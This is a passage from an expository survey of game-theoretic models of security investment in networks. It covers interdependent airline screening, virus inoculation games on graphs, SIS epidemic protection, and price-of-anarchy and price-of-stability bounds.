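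The smaller carriers, roughly those ranked below 33rd by volume, soon invested fully. The thirteen largest stopped investing because they received so many transferred bags that screening their own gave them little protection. Kearns and Ortiz then held the three largest at full investment to demonstrate tipping. The simulation uses real transfer patterns, but they chose the risk and the price for illustration, so it shows which carriers have the weakest incentive to screen rather than how many would do so.

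### What the protection covers

So far, protection has stopped only direct losses. If it also stops losses passed on by others, as El Al's screening did, the problem becomes free-riding instead of coordination. With the two-player figures, free-riding is inefficient only when protection is priced between 280 and 460. In that range nobody buys it, although one purchase would reduce the total cost. The price of anarchy and the price of stability both peak at $560/380$, or about 1.47, whereas the price of anarchy could reach 3.5 when protection stopped only direct losses.

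Games with complete protection can have more than one equilibrium, since either of two identical players may be the one who protects. Kunreuther and Heal write that the equilibrium is unique, but this is true only of the number of players who protect.

*Strategic Investment in Protection in Networked Systems* (Leduc and Momot, 2017) examines which members of a network protect themselves when each knows only its own number of neighbours. If protection stops infections from neighbours, as vaccines and antivirus software do, members with many neighbours buy it and those with few free-ride. If it stops only direct failures, as baggage screening does, members with few neighbours buy it. Those with many neighbours have the least to gain because they are likely to suffer from somebody else's failure anyway, but they are also the most likely to pass failures on. The largest carriers in Kearns and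 Ortiz's simulation are in this position.

### Large random networks

Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, model both kinds of protection together and let infections travel any number of steps. Their network is the kind of large random graph described earlier, with $d$ neighbours per computer on average. Such a graph has few short loops, so the network around any one computer looks like a tree, and they can treat infections arriving from different neighbours as independent.

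An unprotected computer suffers a direct infection with probability $p$ and catches one from each infected neighbour with probability $q$. Suppose that protection stops all direct infections and reduces the second probability to $q'$. If a share $\gamma$ of owners have protection, the share $h$ of infected computers solves

$$h = \gamma\left(1 - e^{-dq'h}\right) + (1-\gamma)\left(1 - (1-p)e^{-dqh}\right).$$

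The exponentials are the probabilities that no neighbour passes the infection on. Protection reduces an owner's expected loss by

$$L\left(e^{-dq'h} - (1-p)e^{-dqh}\right).$$

Strong protection has $q' = 0$. Its value falls as it spreads, and there is one equilibrium. If some owners buy it and others do not, both choices must cost the same, so everyone pays $c$ on average and the price of anarchy is

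$$\max_\gamma \frac{c}{\gamma c + h(\gamma)L}.$$

Weak protection has $q' = q$, and its value is $pLe^{-dqh}$. This is the two-player formula with $e^{-dqh}$ in place of $1-q$. The value rises as protection spreads and infections become rarer, so there are two thresholds with two equilibria between them. If nobody buys protection, the ratio to the optimum is $h(0)L/c$.

Lelarge and Bolot use the same figures as the earlier example, $p = 0.01$, $q = 0.5$ and $d = 10$. Without protection, 99.3% of computers become infected. Suppose protection costs 0.5% of the loss. If it is strong, everyone buys it, because even the last unprotected owner faces a direct risk of 1%. If it is weak, everyone buying it is still an equilibrium, but so is nobody buying it, because an owner who bought it alone would almost certainly catch the infection from a neighbour. The equilibrium where nobody buys it costs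 about 199 times the optimum.

At higher prices, intermediate quality matters too. The next table shows the solutions to their equations at the price used earlier, 45% of the loss. Its middle row is the earlier case with two equilibria.

| Risk of catching it from an infected neighbour, with protection | Owners who protect in equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
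| 0 | 74% | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 96% or none | 1.40 | 2.21 |
| 0.5 | None | 2.21 | 2.21 |

In the middle row, even the better equilibrium is inefficient. The 4% of owners who go without keep the infection alive, and about a fifth of all computers catch it, whereas nobody would if everyone had protection. (A third equilibrium lies between the two in the table and affects neither ratio.)

The first two rows also show that better technology can reduce adoption, an effect that Lelarge and Bolot call counter-intuitive. Perfect protection attracts 74% of owners, while the leakier product can attract 96%, because its users need one another to make up for its faults. Yet with the perfect product, 12% of computers become infected instead of 20%, and the average owner pays 0.45 of the loss instead of 0.63, so adoption rates are a poor guide to how well a network is doing.

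Lelarge later concluded that when others' protection increases one's own incentive to protect, the result is usually a coordination problem with a very high price of anarchy. The worst equilibria in these models all come from this complementarity, even though it means that protection encourages more protection.

### Infections that come back

A computer cleaned of a virus can catch it again. The standard model of this is susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS), in which infected nodes recover at a constant rate and become susceptible again. Infection may then persist indefinitely, and the natural cost of going without protection is proportional to the share of time a node spends infected.

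Hayel, Trajanovski and colleagues (2014), in *Complete game-theoretic characterization of SIS epidemics protection strategies*, let each node either buy full immunity at a price of $c$ or take its chances. In a network where every node is linked to every other, let $\tau$ be the infection rate across a link divided by the recovery rate. If $k$ nodes have no protection, a common approximation that treats nodes' infections as independent gives each of them a long-run probability of infection of

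$$v(k) = 1 - \frac{1}{\tau(k-1)},$$

or zero if this is negative. An unprotected node pays $L\,v(k)$.

This is a congestion game, and in fact a version of Pigou's two roads. Protection is the wide road, whose cost never changes. Going without is the narrow road, which gets worse as more nodes take it. The game therefore has a potential function,

$$\Phi(k) = c(n-k) + L\sum_{j=2}^{k} v(j),$$

and so a pure equilibrium. For $c$ below $L$, the number of unprotected nodes in equilibrium is $1/\big(\tau(1-c/L)\big)$, rounded up, or $n$ if that is smaller.

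Suppose that 50 nodes have $\tau = 0.1$, $L = 100$ and $c = 52$. In equilibrium, 21 nodes are unprotected and spend half their time infected, at a cost of 50 each. Protecting the other 29 costs 52 each, so the total cost is 2,558. A planner would leave only 11 nodes unprotected, too few to sustain the infection, so the only cost would be protecting the other 39 at 52 each, or 2,028. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 1.26.

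Hayel and colleagues write the price of anarchy the other way up, as the optimum divided by the equilibrium. In the convention used here, their bound is

$$\text{PoA} \le \frac{n}{n - 1 - 1/\tau},$$

which is 1.28 in the example. If every node instead randomises with the same probability, each expects to pay 52, and the ratio reaches the bound.

With $\tau$ fixed, the bound tends to 1 as $n$ grows, because each node acquires ever more neighbours and almost everyone has to buy protection in any case. This limit therefore doesn't show that large communities need no planner. If $\tau$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so that $\tau n$ stays at 5 as in the example, the bound tends to 1.25. Lelarge and Bolot's strong protection gives a maximum of about 1.21 when $dq$ is also 5. The two models describe infection quite differently, so their similar results suggest that the modest loss comes from complete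 immunity and the free-riding it encourages.

Networks with more structure can have several equilibria. Hayel and colleagues also studied two groups in which each node is linked to every node of the other group and to none in its own. The infection persists only if the number of unprotected nodes in one group, multiplied by the number in the other, exceeds $1/\tau^2$. Suppose each group has ten nodes, $1/\tau^2 = 10.5$, and protection costs 2% of $L$. One equilibrium leaves all of one group and one node of the other unprotected, so nine nodes are protected, which is optimal. Another leaves three nodes unprotected in each group, so fourteen are protected. The price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is $14/9$, or about 1.56. Nobody becomes infected in either equilibrium, so the extra cost of the second comes entirely from unnecessary protection.

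For such networks, Hayel and colleagues conclude that decentralised choice often cannot lose more than half the attainable welfare, which would mean a price of anarchy of at most 2. Their bound does not establish this, because its reciprocal, which is the upper limit on the price of anarchy, is always greater than 2.

Recent work models infection and behaviour more realistically. Maitra, Hota and Srivastava (2025), in *Bi-Virus SIS Epidemic Propagation under Mutation and Game-theoretic Protection Adoption*, consider a well-mixed population with two strains of a virus and protection that only reduces the risk of infection. If the more infectious strain can mutate into the less infectious one, both persist in equilibrium when the mutation rate is below a threshold, and only the less infectious one survives above it. If only the less infectious strain can mutate, the two cannot coexist. The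 paper studies how many people protect themselves and how many fall ill, but not how far the equilibrium is from the optimum.

When immunity lasts, people must also decide when to protect themselves. In *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization*, Liu and Dayanıklı (2026) let people choose how much to socialise and how quickly to seek vaccination during an epidemic in which recovery gives immunity. In equilibrium, people seek vaccination up to a certain date and then stop, and they continue for longer if they take the number of infected people into account. Liu and Dayanıklı build on earlier work by Doncel, Gast and Gaujal, who found that self-interested people stop sooner than a planner would want. They free-ride by stopping once other people's immunity has made their own less urgent.

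## A virus on a graph: how the network's shape sets the worst case

In the examples so far, free-riding on protection that stops every infection did little harm, and the price of anarchy stayed below 1.6. But in most of those examples, every player had the same place in the network. On a real network, one computer may be the only connection between hundreds of others, and its owner may have no more reason to protect it than anyone else. The price of anarchy can then grow in proportion to the number of players.

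### What an outcome costs

*Inoculation Strategies for Victims of Viruses* (Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy, 2005) introduces the standard game for studying this. The players are the $n$ nodes of a connected graph. Each node either pays $C$ for protection that never fails or stays unprotected. A virus then starts at a node chosen uniformly at random. If that node is protected, nothing happens. Otherwise the virus infects it and every node it can reach along a path of unprotected nodes, and each infected node loses $L$.

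Deleting the protected nodes leaves the attack graph. This falls into connected components, and a virus that starts in one component infects all of it and nothing else. A node in a component of $k$ nodes therefore catches the virus with probability $k/n$ and expects to lose $Lk/n$, so the whole component expects to lose $Lk^2/n$. If $I$ is the set of protected nodes and the components have sizes $k_1, \dots, k_\ell$, the social cost is

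$$C\,|I| + \frac{L}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} k_i^2.$$

Because component sizes are squared, the total cost depends heavily on how finely the protected nodes divide the rest. Two components of 50 nodes cost half as much as one of 100.

### When a node buys protection

Suppose that a node would be in a component of $S$ nodes, counting itself, if it went without protection. It would then expect to lose $LS/n$, which equals the price of protection when $S$ is

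$$t = \frac{Cn}{L}.$$

An outcome is a pure equilibrium if no component has more than $t$ nodes and any protected node that dropped its protection would end up in a component of at least $t$ nodes. For mixed equilibria, the expected component size replaces $S$, and it must be exactly $t$ for any node that randomises.

If twelve computers are connected in a line, with $L = 12$ and $C = 4$, an unprotected computer's expected loss equals the size of its component, and $t$ is 4.

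| Protected computers | Component sizes | Social cost | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 20 + 9 = 29 | No |
| 2, 5, 8, 11 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 16 + 14 = 30 | Yes |
| 1, 6, 7, 12 | 4, 4 | 16 + 32 = 48 | Yes |

The first row is the optimum. It is unstable because computer 4, for example, could drop its protection, join a component of three and reduce its cost from 4 to 3. In the last row every computer has a cost of exactly 4. No equilibrium can have a higher total cost, since any player can limit its cost to $C$ by buying protection, so the price of anarchy is $48/29$, or about 1.66. Both equilibria in the table have four protected computers, and their costs differ only because of where those computers are. In the worse one, computers 6 and 7 are adjacent, although one of them would be enough to split the chain, and protecting 1 and 12 only keeps those two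 computers from being at the end of a longer chain.

The externality has a simple form here. When a node in a component of $k$ buys protection, it saves itself $Lk/n$. If its departure splits the other $k-1$ nodes into pieces of sizes $k_1, k_2, \dots$, the players' total losses fall by

$$\frac{L}{n}\Big(k^2 - \sum_j k_j^2\Big).$$

If the other nodes stay connected, the bracket is $k^2 - (k-1)^2 = 2k-1$, so protecting even the least useful node saves society almost twice what it saves that node. Aspnes and colleagues proved that a planner therefore keeps protecting nodes until no component has more than $(t+1)/2$ nodes (or 1, if that is larger). Selfish players tolerate components of up to $t$ nodes. Protecting a node that holds many pieces together can save society far more than $2k-1$, so the benefit also depends on the network's shape.

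Other players' protection can only shrink the component that a node would join, so the choices are substitutes. This game always has a pure equilibrium, although games with substitutes may lack one. Call a component large if it has more than $t$ nodes and small otherwise, and consider the number of nodes in large components minus the number in small ones. A node that saves money by buying protection leaves a large component, which lowers this difference by at least 1. A node that saves money by dropping protection ends up in a small component, which also lowers it by 1. The difference lies between $-n$ and $n$, so players who make such switches one at a time reach an equilibrium within $2n$ moves.

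This assumes that players know how large their component is, which depends on the choices of distant players. In *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy*, Chatterjee, Schmid and Schmid (2019) let players see only how their neighbours fare. Successful strategies spread from neighbour to neighbour, and players occasionally change strategy at random. The long-run average cost can be well above that of the worst equilibrium. When $C$ is below $L$, no equilibrium costs more than $Cn$, but the total cost rises to $Ln$ if the population drifts into having no protection.

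### The star

In a star, one central node is linked to all the others, which have no other links. Take 100 computers and let $C = L = 1$, so that $t$ is 100. If nobody has protection, any starting point infects everybody, and the social cost is $100^2/100 = 100$. This is an equilibrium, because each computer pays 1 with or without protection. If only the centre has protection, each of the other 99 is a component of its own, and the social cost is

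$$1 + \frac{99}{100} = 1.99.$$

The price of anarchy is about 50. For $n$ computers it is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$. Protecting the centre saves its owner 1, exactly what it costs, and saves the others 98.01 between them. (With these figures the owner is indifferent, so protecting the centre alone is also an equilibrium, but it stops being one if protection costs any more.)

The price of anarchy is at most $n$ on any graph. A player can limit its cost to $C$ by buying protection and to $L$ by not buying it, so an equilibrium costs at most $\min\{C, L\}\,n$. An unprotected node has an expected loss of at least $L/n$, since the virus starts there with probability $1/n$. If $C$ is at least $L/n$, every outcome therefore costs at least $L$ in total, and the price of anarchy is at most $\min\{C,L\}\,n/L \le n$. If $C$ is below $L/n$, everyone buys protection and the outcome is optimal. Aspnes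 and colleagues call a worst case of order $n$ "unacceptable" and take it as an argument for central control.

### Networks without a hub

Few real networks have a node linked to every other node, as a star does. In *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023) proved that the ratio is at most of order $\sqrt{n\Delta}$ when no node has more than $\Delta$ neighbours. Po-An Chen, Mary David and David Kempe, who studied altruistic players in this game, had stated the bound without proof in 2010.

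Suppose that the planner protects $\gamma$ nodes, with $\gamma \ge 1$. The graph is connected, so every component of the attack graph must be next to a protected node. Each protected node has at most $\Delta$ neighbours, so there are at most $\gamma\Delta$ components. The sum of squares is smallest when the components are all the same size, which makes it at least $(n-\gamma)^2/(\gamma\Delta)$. With $m = \min\{C, L\}$, the optimal cost is therefore at least

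$$m\left(\gamma + \frac{(n-\gamma)^2}{n\gamma\Delta}\right) \;\ge\; m\left(\gamma + \frac{n}{\gamma\Delta} - \frac{2}{\Delta}\right) \;\ge\; m\left(2\sqrt{\frac{n}{\Delta}} - \frac{2}{\Delta}\right).$$

The first step expands the square and drops a small positive term. The second uses the fact that $a + b \ge 2\sqrt{ab}$. An equilibrium costs at most $mn$, so $m$ cancels and

$$\text{PoA} \;\le\; \frac{n\Delta}{2\left(\sqrt{n\Delta} - 1\right)},$$

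which is about $\sqrt{n\Delta}/2$ for large $n$. If the planner protects nobody, the optimum costs $Ln$, no equilibrium costs more, and the ratio is 1.

For the star with 100 nodes, $\Delta$ is 99 and the bound is within 0.01 of the true ratio. For a million computers with at most ten neighbours each, the bound is about 1,600, compared with 500,000 for a star of that size. This is still large, and the true ratio comes close to it on some networks.

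To build one, DiCicco and colleagues start with about $2\sqrt{n/\Delta}$ hubs, each linked to $\Delta$ others, and replace every link with a chain of about $\sqrt{n/\Delta}$ ordinary computers. For example, 100 hubs with four links each have 200 links between them. If each link becomes a chain of 50 computers, the network has 10,100 in all. With $C = L = 1$, having no protection anywhere is an equilibrium that costs 10,100. Protecting just the hubs costs

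$$100 + \frac{200 \times 50^2}{10{,}100} \approx 149.5,$$

so the price of anarchy is at least 67, while the upper bound is 101. In general, networks of this kind have a ratio of at least about $\sqrt{n\Delta}/3$ when $C = L$. The order of the bound is therefore right for every $\Delta$, provided that $n$ is large enough to fit the chains in.

### Networks that are easy or hard to cut

When $C = L$, leaving every computer unprotected is an equilibrium on every graph, with total cost $Ln$. The ratio then depends only on how few computers a planner must protect to cut the graph into small pieces. The table compares four networks of 10,000 computers with $C = L = 1$.

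| Network | Worst equilibrium | Planner's cost | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 10,000 | 2.0 | 5,000 |
| Ring | 10,000 | 198 | 50 |
| Square grid | 10,000 | at most 1,124 | at least 8.9 |
| Every pair linked | 10,000 | 7,500 | 1.33 |

The planner protects every hundredth computer on the ring, and four full rows and four full columns on the grid, where protection costs 784 and infections cost 340. If every pair is linked, protection can't split the remaining computers into separate components, so the planner can only shrink the single component, ideally to half the computers. An unprotected computer loses $x$ when a share $x$ of all computers is unprotected, so this is Pigou's example again, with the same ratio of $4/3$.

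The same pattern holds for whole families of graphs. Camille Jordan proved in 1869 that every tree (a connected graph without cycles) has a node whose removal leaves no piece with more than half the nodes. By removing such nodes repeatedly, a planner can reduce every piece to at most $\sqrt n$ nodes with at most about $2\sqrt n$ removals. Protecting the removed nodes costs at most about $2C\sqrt n$. Each remaining node catches the virus with probability at most $1/\sqrt n$, which adds at most $L\sqrt n$ to the expected cost. DiCicco and colleagues conclude that the price of anarchy of every tree is at least of order $\sqrt n$ when $C$ is at least $L$ and the ratio $C/L$ stays fixed. The price of anarchy is of this order for a line and of order $n$, the worst possible, for a star.

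Planar graphs, which can be drawn on paper without crossing links, are somewhat harder to cut. Richard Lipton and Robert Tarjan proved that removing on the order of $\sqrt n$ nodes splits a planar graph into parts with at most half the nodes each. Repeating this to get $\ell$ roughly equal pieces removes on the order of $\sqrt{n\ell}$ nodes, and infections then cost on the order of $n/\ell$. These two quantities are equal when $\ell = n^{1/3}$, so the optimum costs at most on the order of $n^{2/3}$. Under the same conditions on $C$ and $L$, the price of anarchy of a planar graph is therefore at least of order $n^{1/3}$. This lower bound cannot be improved for planar graphs in general, because Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer showed in 2006 that the square grid has a ratio of this order.

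By contrast, in a random graph where each pair of nodes is linked with the same probability, the price of anarchy almost certainly stays below a constant however large the network grows, provided the average number of neighbours exceeds one by a fixed margin. Such a graph is so well connected that, for some fixed shares $\delta$ and $\epsilon$, removing any $\delta n$ of its $n$ nodes leaves a connected component of at least $\epsilon n$ nodes. A planner must therefore either protect more than $\delta n$ nodes, at a cost of more than $C\delta n$, or accept expected losses of at least $L\epsilon^2 n$. Both bounds grow in proportion to $n$, as does the cost of the worst equilibrium.

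A constant ratio therefore doesn't mean that the players on such a network fare well. In the table, players in the fully linked network are as badly off in equilibrium as those in the star. Their price of anarchy is low because a planner could reduce their cost by only a quarter, whereas protecting one machine in the star would remove nearly all of the cost. The ratio measures how much players could gain from coordination, and it ranks these networks in the wrong order if used as a measure of danger.

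*Existence Theorems and Approximation Algorithms for Generalized Network Security Games* (Kumar, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2010) gives a bound that covers all these cases. The vertex expansion $\alpha$ of a graph is the largest number such that every set of at most half the nodes has at least $\alpha$ times as many neighbours outside the set as it has members. The price of anarchy is at most a constant times $1/\alpha$. In the star with 100 nodes, 50 outer nodes share a single neighbour, so $1/\alpha$ is 50, which is close to the true ratio. For the ring of 10,000, $1/\alpha$ is 2,500, fifty times the true ratio, because half the ring has only two neighbours outside it, but a planner has to make a hundred cuts to lower the cost.

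*Controlling negative diffusion*, a thesis chapter on the same research, suggests that a planner with a limited budget could use this bound to choose which nodes to protect, by splitting the network into clusters with high expansion. Splitting the network reduces infections, but high expansion inside a cluster only means that the planner could do little more there.

Epidemic models in which everybody mixes also give bounds that do not grow with the population. *Equilibrium and Selfish Behavior in Network Contagion* (Zhang and Kapoor, 2025) studies a very large population whose members choose among precautions such as wearing masks or staying at home. Each precaution has its own payoff and effect on transmission, and people who recover are immune. If each precaution reduces a person's contacts with all groups by the same factor, the price of anarchy is at most $e^{R_0}/R_0$, where $R_0$ is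 the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate when people take the least care. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization estimated that $R_0$ was between 1.4 and 2.4, which gives bounds from 2.9 to 4.6. With several populations, such as countries, the bound also grows exponentially with $R_0$, and it grows faster when the populations mix more.

### Why cheaper protection may not help much

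Making protection cheaper lowers the price of anarchy in the star, but the ratio still grows in proportion to $n$. Suppose the price of protection in the star of 100 computers falls from 1 to 0.5, so that $t$ is 50. Leaving every computer unprotected is no longer an equilibrium, but protecting 50 of the outer computers and not the centre is. The centre and the other 49 outer computers form a component of exactly 50, so each of the 100 computers has a cost of 0.5 and the social cost is 50. Protecting only the centre would give a social cost of 1.49, so the price of anarchy has fallen from 50 to 34.

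Players respond to the lower price by buying more protection, but only until the expected loss from going without is no more than the new price. In the worst equilibrium, each player still pays that price or bears an equal expected loss. DiCicco and colleagues conclude more generally that if the price falls from $L$ to $C'$ and some equilibrium of the new game costs $C'n$, the ratio is still at least $C'/L$ times what it was, because the optimal cost cannot rise when protection gets cheaper. A 50% price cut can therefore at best halve the ratio, on a network of any size.

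They proved that an equilibrium of this kind exists on every star, and on every graph in which all nodes have equivalent positions, such as a ring, for any price between $L/n$ and $L$. If every node on a ring buys protection with the same probability $p$, the expected size of the component that a node would join falls continuously from $n$ to 1 as $p$ rises from 0 to 1. At some value of $p$, that size equals $t$. Every node is then indifferent between buying protection and going without it, so this is a mixed equilibrium, and each node's expected cost is $C$.

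A large enough subsidy does limit the worst-case ratio. For prices between $L/n$ and $L$, the general bound above is $Cn/L$, which equals $t$. To guarantee a ratio of at most 10 on any graph, a subsidy would have to bring the price down to $10L/n$. With 100 computers, that price is a tenth of the loss from an infection, but with a million it is a hundred-thousandth.

### A virus with a shorter reach

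Some infections die out after a few steps, which changes both the ratio and whether equilibria exist. Kumar and colleagues limit the virus to $d$ hops from its starting point. With $d = 1$, it infects only the starting node and that node's unprotected neighbours, and a pure equilibrium always exists.

The one-hop price of anarchy is at most $\Delta + 1$. An unprotected node can be infected from at most $\Delta + 1$ starting points, itself and its neighbours, so each player's equilibrium cost is at most $L(\Delta+1)/n$ and the total is at most $L(\Delta+1)$. If $C \ge L/n$, the optimum costs at least $L$, which gives the bound. If $C < L/n$, everyone buys protection and the ratio is 1. The thesis chapter adds this second case, which is missing from the published proof.

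For the star this bound is $n$, but the true ratio is much lower. With 100 computers, $C = L = 1$ and no protection, the centre is sure to catch the virus, while each of the others catches it only if it starts there or at the centre. The social cost is $1 + 99 \times 0.02 = 2.98$, about 1.5 times the optimum of 1.99. If the virus can spread two hops, the game is the same as with unlimited spread, because any two computers in a star are at most two hops apart.

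One hop is still enough to cause serious waste on other networks. Suppose that nine servers are each linked to all of 1,000 laptops, that protection costs 10, and that every dangerous starting point adds 1 to a computer's expected loss. If all the laptops and none of the servers are protected, a laptop that dropped its protection would have ten dangerous starting points, itself and the nine servers. Its expected loss would be 10, the same as the cost of protection, so it would gain nothing by switching. Each server has an expected loss of only 1, because its only dangerous starting point is itself, so it would not gain from protection either. This equilibrium costs $10{,}000 + 9 = 10{,}009$. Protecting only the servers would cost $90 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}090$, so the price of anarchy is at least 9.18.

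When the virus's hop limit is more than one but finite, a pure equilibrium may not exist. Kumar and colleagues give an example with nine nodes and a two-hop virus, in which only three nodes, A, B and C, would ever consider protection. Each of them wants it if the virus could reach it from more than seven starting nodes. When none of the three is protected, the virus could reach each of them from all nine, so one of them, say A, buys protection. B is then exposed to seven starting nodes and C to eight, so C buys it too. This leaves A exposed to only seven, so A gives up its protection. B is now exposed to eight and buys protection, after which C gives it up, and the cycle continues without end. The thesis chapter has a 15-node version in which all players have the same costs.

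If a virus can spread only one hop and a virus starting at one node threatens another, the reverse is also true, regardless of what other nodes do. If it can spread any distance, everyone in a component faces the same risk. Under a two-hop limit, whether a node's neighbours can infect one another depends on that node's choice, and two nodes in the same component can face different risks. Kumar and colleagues proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete for every limit of two hops or more.

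### When one infected neighbour is not enough

People may accept a rumour or adopt a habit only after several acquaintances have done so. DiCicco and colleagues study a version of the game in which the contagion starts at two random nodes and spreads to any other unprotected node only if at least two of that node's neighbours are infected.

This makes the star harmless. An outer node's only neighbour is the centre, so it is in danger only if the contagion starts at one of those two nodes, which happens with probability $2/n$. With 100 nodes and $C = L = 1$, no outer node buys protection, and the centre pays 1 whether it buys or not. Every equilibrium therefore has a total cost of $1 + 99 \times 0.02 = 2.98$. A planner cannot improve on this, because protecting the centre no longer helps anyone else.

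The same problem arises if the network has two centres, linked to each other and to all the other nodes. Any two starting points then infect everything. If the contagion starts at two outer nodes, for example, both centres have two infected neighbours, so they become infected and then infect the rest. Having no protection is an equilibrium that costs 100. Protecting both centres costs $2 + 98 \times 0.02 = 3.96$, so the price of anarchy is at least 25, and it again grows in proportion to $n$. A higher threshold for infection therefore helps on some networks but leaves others with the same kind of worst case.

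### Finding the nodes to protect

The planner's solution is easy to see in the examples, but Aspnes and colleagues proved that computing the social optimum is NP-hard in general. If the planner knows how many nodes to protect, the task is to remove that many from the graph to minimize the sum of the squared component sizes, which they call the sum-of-squares partition problem. They gave an algorithm that repeatedly looks for sparse cuts and gets within a factor of order $\log^2 n$ of the optimum, and later improved the factor to $\log^{1.5} n$.

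Kumar and colleagues reduced the factor to order $\log n$ with a linear program. Each node has a variable between 0 and 1 for how protected it is, and each pair of nodes has a variable for how well separated they are. A pair's separation cannot exceed the total protection on any path between the two nodes. Solving this fractional problem is fast, and rounding the solution gives a list of nodes to protect. If the virus can spread at most $d$ hops, the same approach gets within a factor of $2d$, which is 2 for a one-hop virus.

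Players can reach a pure equilibrium in at most $2n$ moves, but finding the one with the lowest or highest social cost is NP-hard. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, both can be found by starting with every player protected or with none protected and letting players switch one at a time. That method fails here because when one player buys protection, another may give it up, and the final equilibrium depends on who moves first.

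Kumar and colleagues therefore simulated the game to see what selfish players reach in practice. They used two kinds of artificial network, one modelled on wireless devices that connect when they are close together and the other on the internet, where a few nodes have very many links. Each node's price of protection was random, between 0 and the loss from an infection, and the nodes took turns choosing their cheapest option. With a one-hop virus, the resulting equilibria cost at most 1.3 times the optimum. With unlimited spread, they cost about 7 times as much on both kinds of network.

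Players who take turns need not end up in the worst equilibrium, so neither figure is a price of anarchy. Both figures also use the linear program's lower bound instead of the optimum, so the true ratios may be smaller. Even so, a factor of 7 suggests that the losses from unlimited spread are not confined to stars and other specially built examples.

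## When even the best equilibrium is poor

A planner whose recommendations people follow need not worry about a price of anarchy of 50 on the star, as long as some equilibrium is close to optimal. Researchers have studied the best equilibrium of security games much less than the worst. The best equilibrium is optimal on some networks but almost as bad as the worst on others.

### The star on either side of one price

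In the inoculation game on a star of $n$ computers, with a price of protection $C$ between $L/n$ and $L$, it is an equilibrium for only the centre to have protection. Without it, the centre would catch the virus wherever it started and lose $L$, which is more than $C$, so it keeps its protection. Each outer computer has an expected loss of only $L/n$, which is less than $C$, so it stays unprotected. This equilibrium is also the optimum, so the price of stability is 1.

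Once $C$ exceeds $L$, nobody buys protection on any network, because no player can lose more than $L$. With 100 computers, $L = 1$ and $C = 1.01$, the only equilibrium costs 100, while protecting the centre alone would cost $1.01 + 0.99 = 2$. The price of stability therefore jumps from 1 to 50. The price of anarchy hardly changes, since it was already about 50 just below $C = L$. Both ratios then fall as protection gets more expensive, to 9.1 at $C = 10$ and to 1 at $C = 99.01$, where protecting the centre no longer reduces the total cost.

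At a price of 1.01, the centre's owner would lose only 0.01 by buying protection. The other 99 owners would each save 0.99 if the centre were protected and would gladly cover that loss, but in this game they can buy protection only for themselves.

*Pay or Play* (Oren, Schapira and Tennenholtz, 2013) studies a wider class of games in which each player either pays a fixed price or accepts a cost that never falls as more players do the same. It shows that the price of stability can grow in proportion to $n$, using one example that works like the star and another that reverses it, so that many players could help a single victim at little cost to themselves. Suppose there are 100 players. One of them loses 1 for every player without protection, itself included, and would have to pay 100.01 to protect itself. Each of the other 99 would pay 0.02 for protection and loses only 0.01 without it. In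 equilibrium nobody buys protection, and the total cost is 100.99. If the other 99 bought it, each would pay only 0.01 more than they lose now, and the total would fall to 2.98.

Both examples rely on differences between the players. Oren and colleagues prove that even the price of anarchy is at most 2 when all players are alike and their loss depends only on how many go without protection, rising with that number at a steady or slowing rate. The fully linked network, with its ratio of 4/3, is one such case.

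### The ring

On a ring no computer is special, yet every equilibrium is far from optimal. Take 10,000 computers with $C = 1$ and $L = 4$, so that a computer wants protection only if it would otherwise be in an unprotected stretch of more than 2,500. A planner would protect every fiftieth computer. That leaves 200 stretches of 49 and costs

$$200 + \frac{4}{10{,}000} \times 200 \times 49^2 \approx 392.$$

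None of the 200 owners would keep paying for protection. An owner who dropped it would join two unprotected stretches into one of 99, and would expect to lose 0.04 instead of paying 1. The 98 neighbours' expected losses would rise by 1.96 in total.

To find the equilibria, suppose that $m$ computers have protection. Each keeps it only if dropping it would create a stretch of at least 2,500 unprotected computers. Adding up the lengths of these stretches counts every unprotected computer twice, once from each end of its current stretch, and every protected computer once. The sum, $20{,}000 - m$, must be at least $2{,}500m$, so $m$ is at most 7. (Eight evenly spaced protected computers just fail this condition, because dropping one would create a stretch of 2,499.) At least four must have protection, or some stretch would be too long.

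| Outcome on the ring | Protected computers | Social cost | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 200 | 392 | 1 |
| Best pure equilibrium | 7 | 5,713 | 14.6 |
| Worst pure equilibrium | 4 | 9,996 | 25.5 |

The price of stability is therefore 14.6, more than half the price of anarchy. A recommendation could at best move the players from the last row to the middle one.

The gap widens on larger rings. A pure equilibrium always has fewer than $2L/C$ protected computers, so a ring of a million still has at most 7, while the planner would protect 2,000. The price of stability is then about 143. Collins (2011), in *Cost Sharing in the Aspnes Inoculation Model*, proved more generally that for $C = 1$ and any fixed $L$ above 1, every equilibrium on the ring, mixed ones included, costs at least on the order of $n$, while the optimum costs about $2\sqrt{nL}$. The best equilibrium is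 therefore worse than the optimum by a factor of order $\sqrt n$.

### Why a joint agreement fails

In the patching game, two companies stuck in the bad equilibrium could both gain by agreeing to patch. Players in the inoculation game cannot escape a bad equilibrium this way. Oren and colleagues prove that in their class of games, no group of players at a pure equilibrium can all gain by switching together. Unprotected players already lose at most the price of protection, so none of them gains by buying it. If a group of protected players could all gain by dropping protection together, each would gain at least as much by dropping it alone, because fewer others would be unprotected, so the outcome would not have been an equilibrium.

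They also prove that the inoculation game always has a Pareto-efficient pure equilibrium, meaning that no other pure outcome would make some player better off without making another worse off. The best equilibrium on the ring is Pareto-efficient in this sense. Moving to the optimum would cut total cost by 93%, but the owner of a newly protected computer would pay 1 for certain instead of facing an expected loss of about 0.57. If owners took turns, each buying protection one year in fifty, everyone's average cost would fall to about 0.04 a year. But an owner whose turn came would save 0.96 by skipping it, so somebody would have to enforce the schedule.

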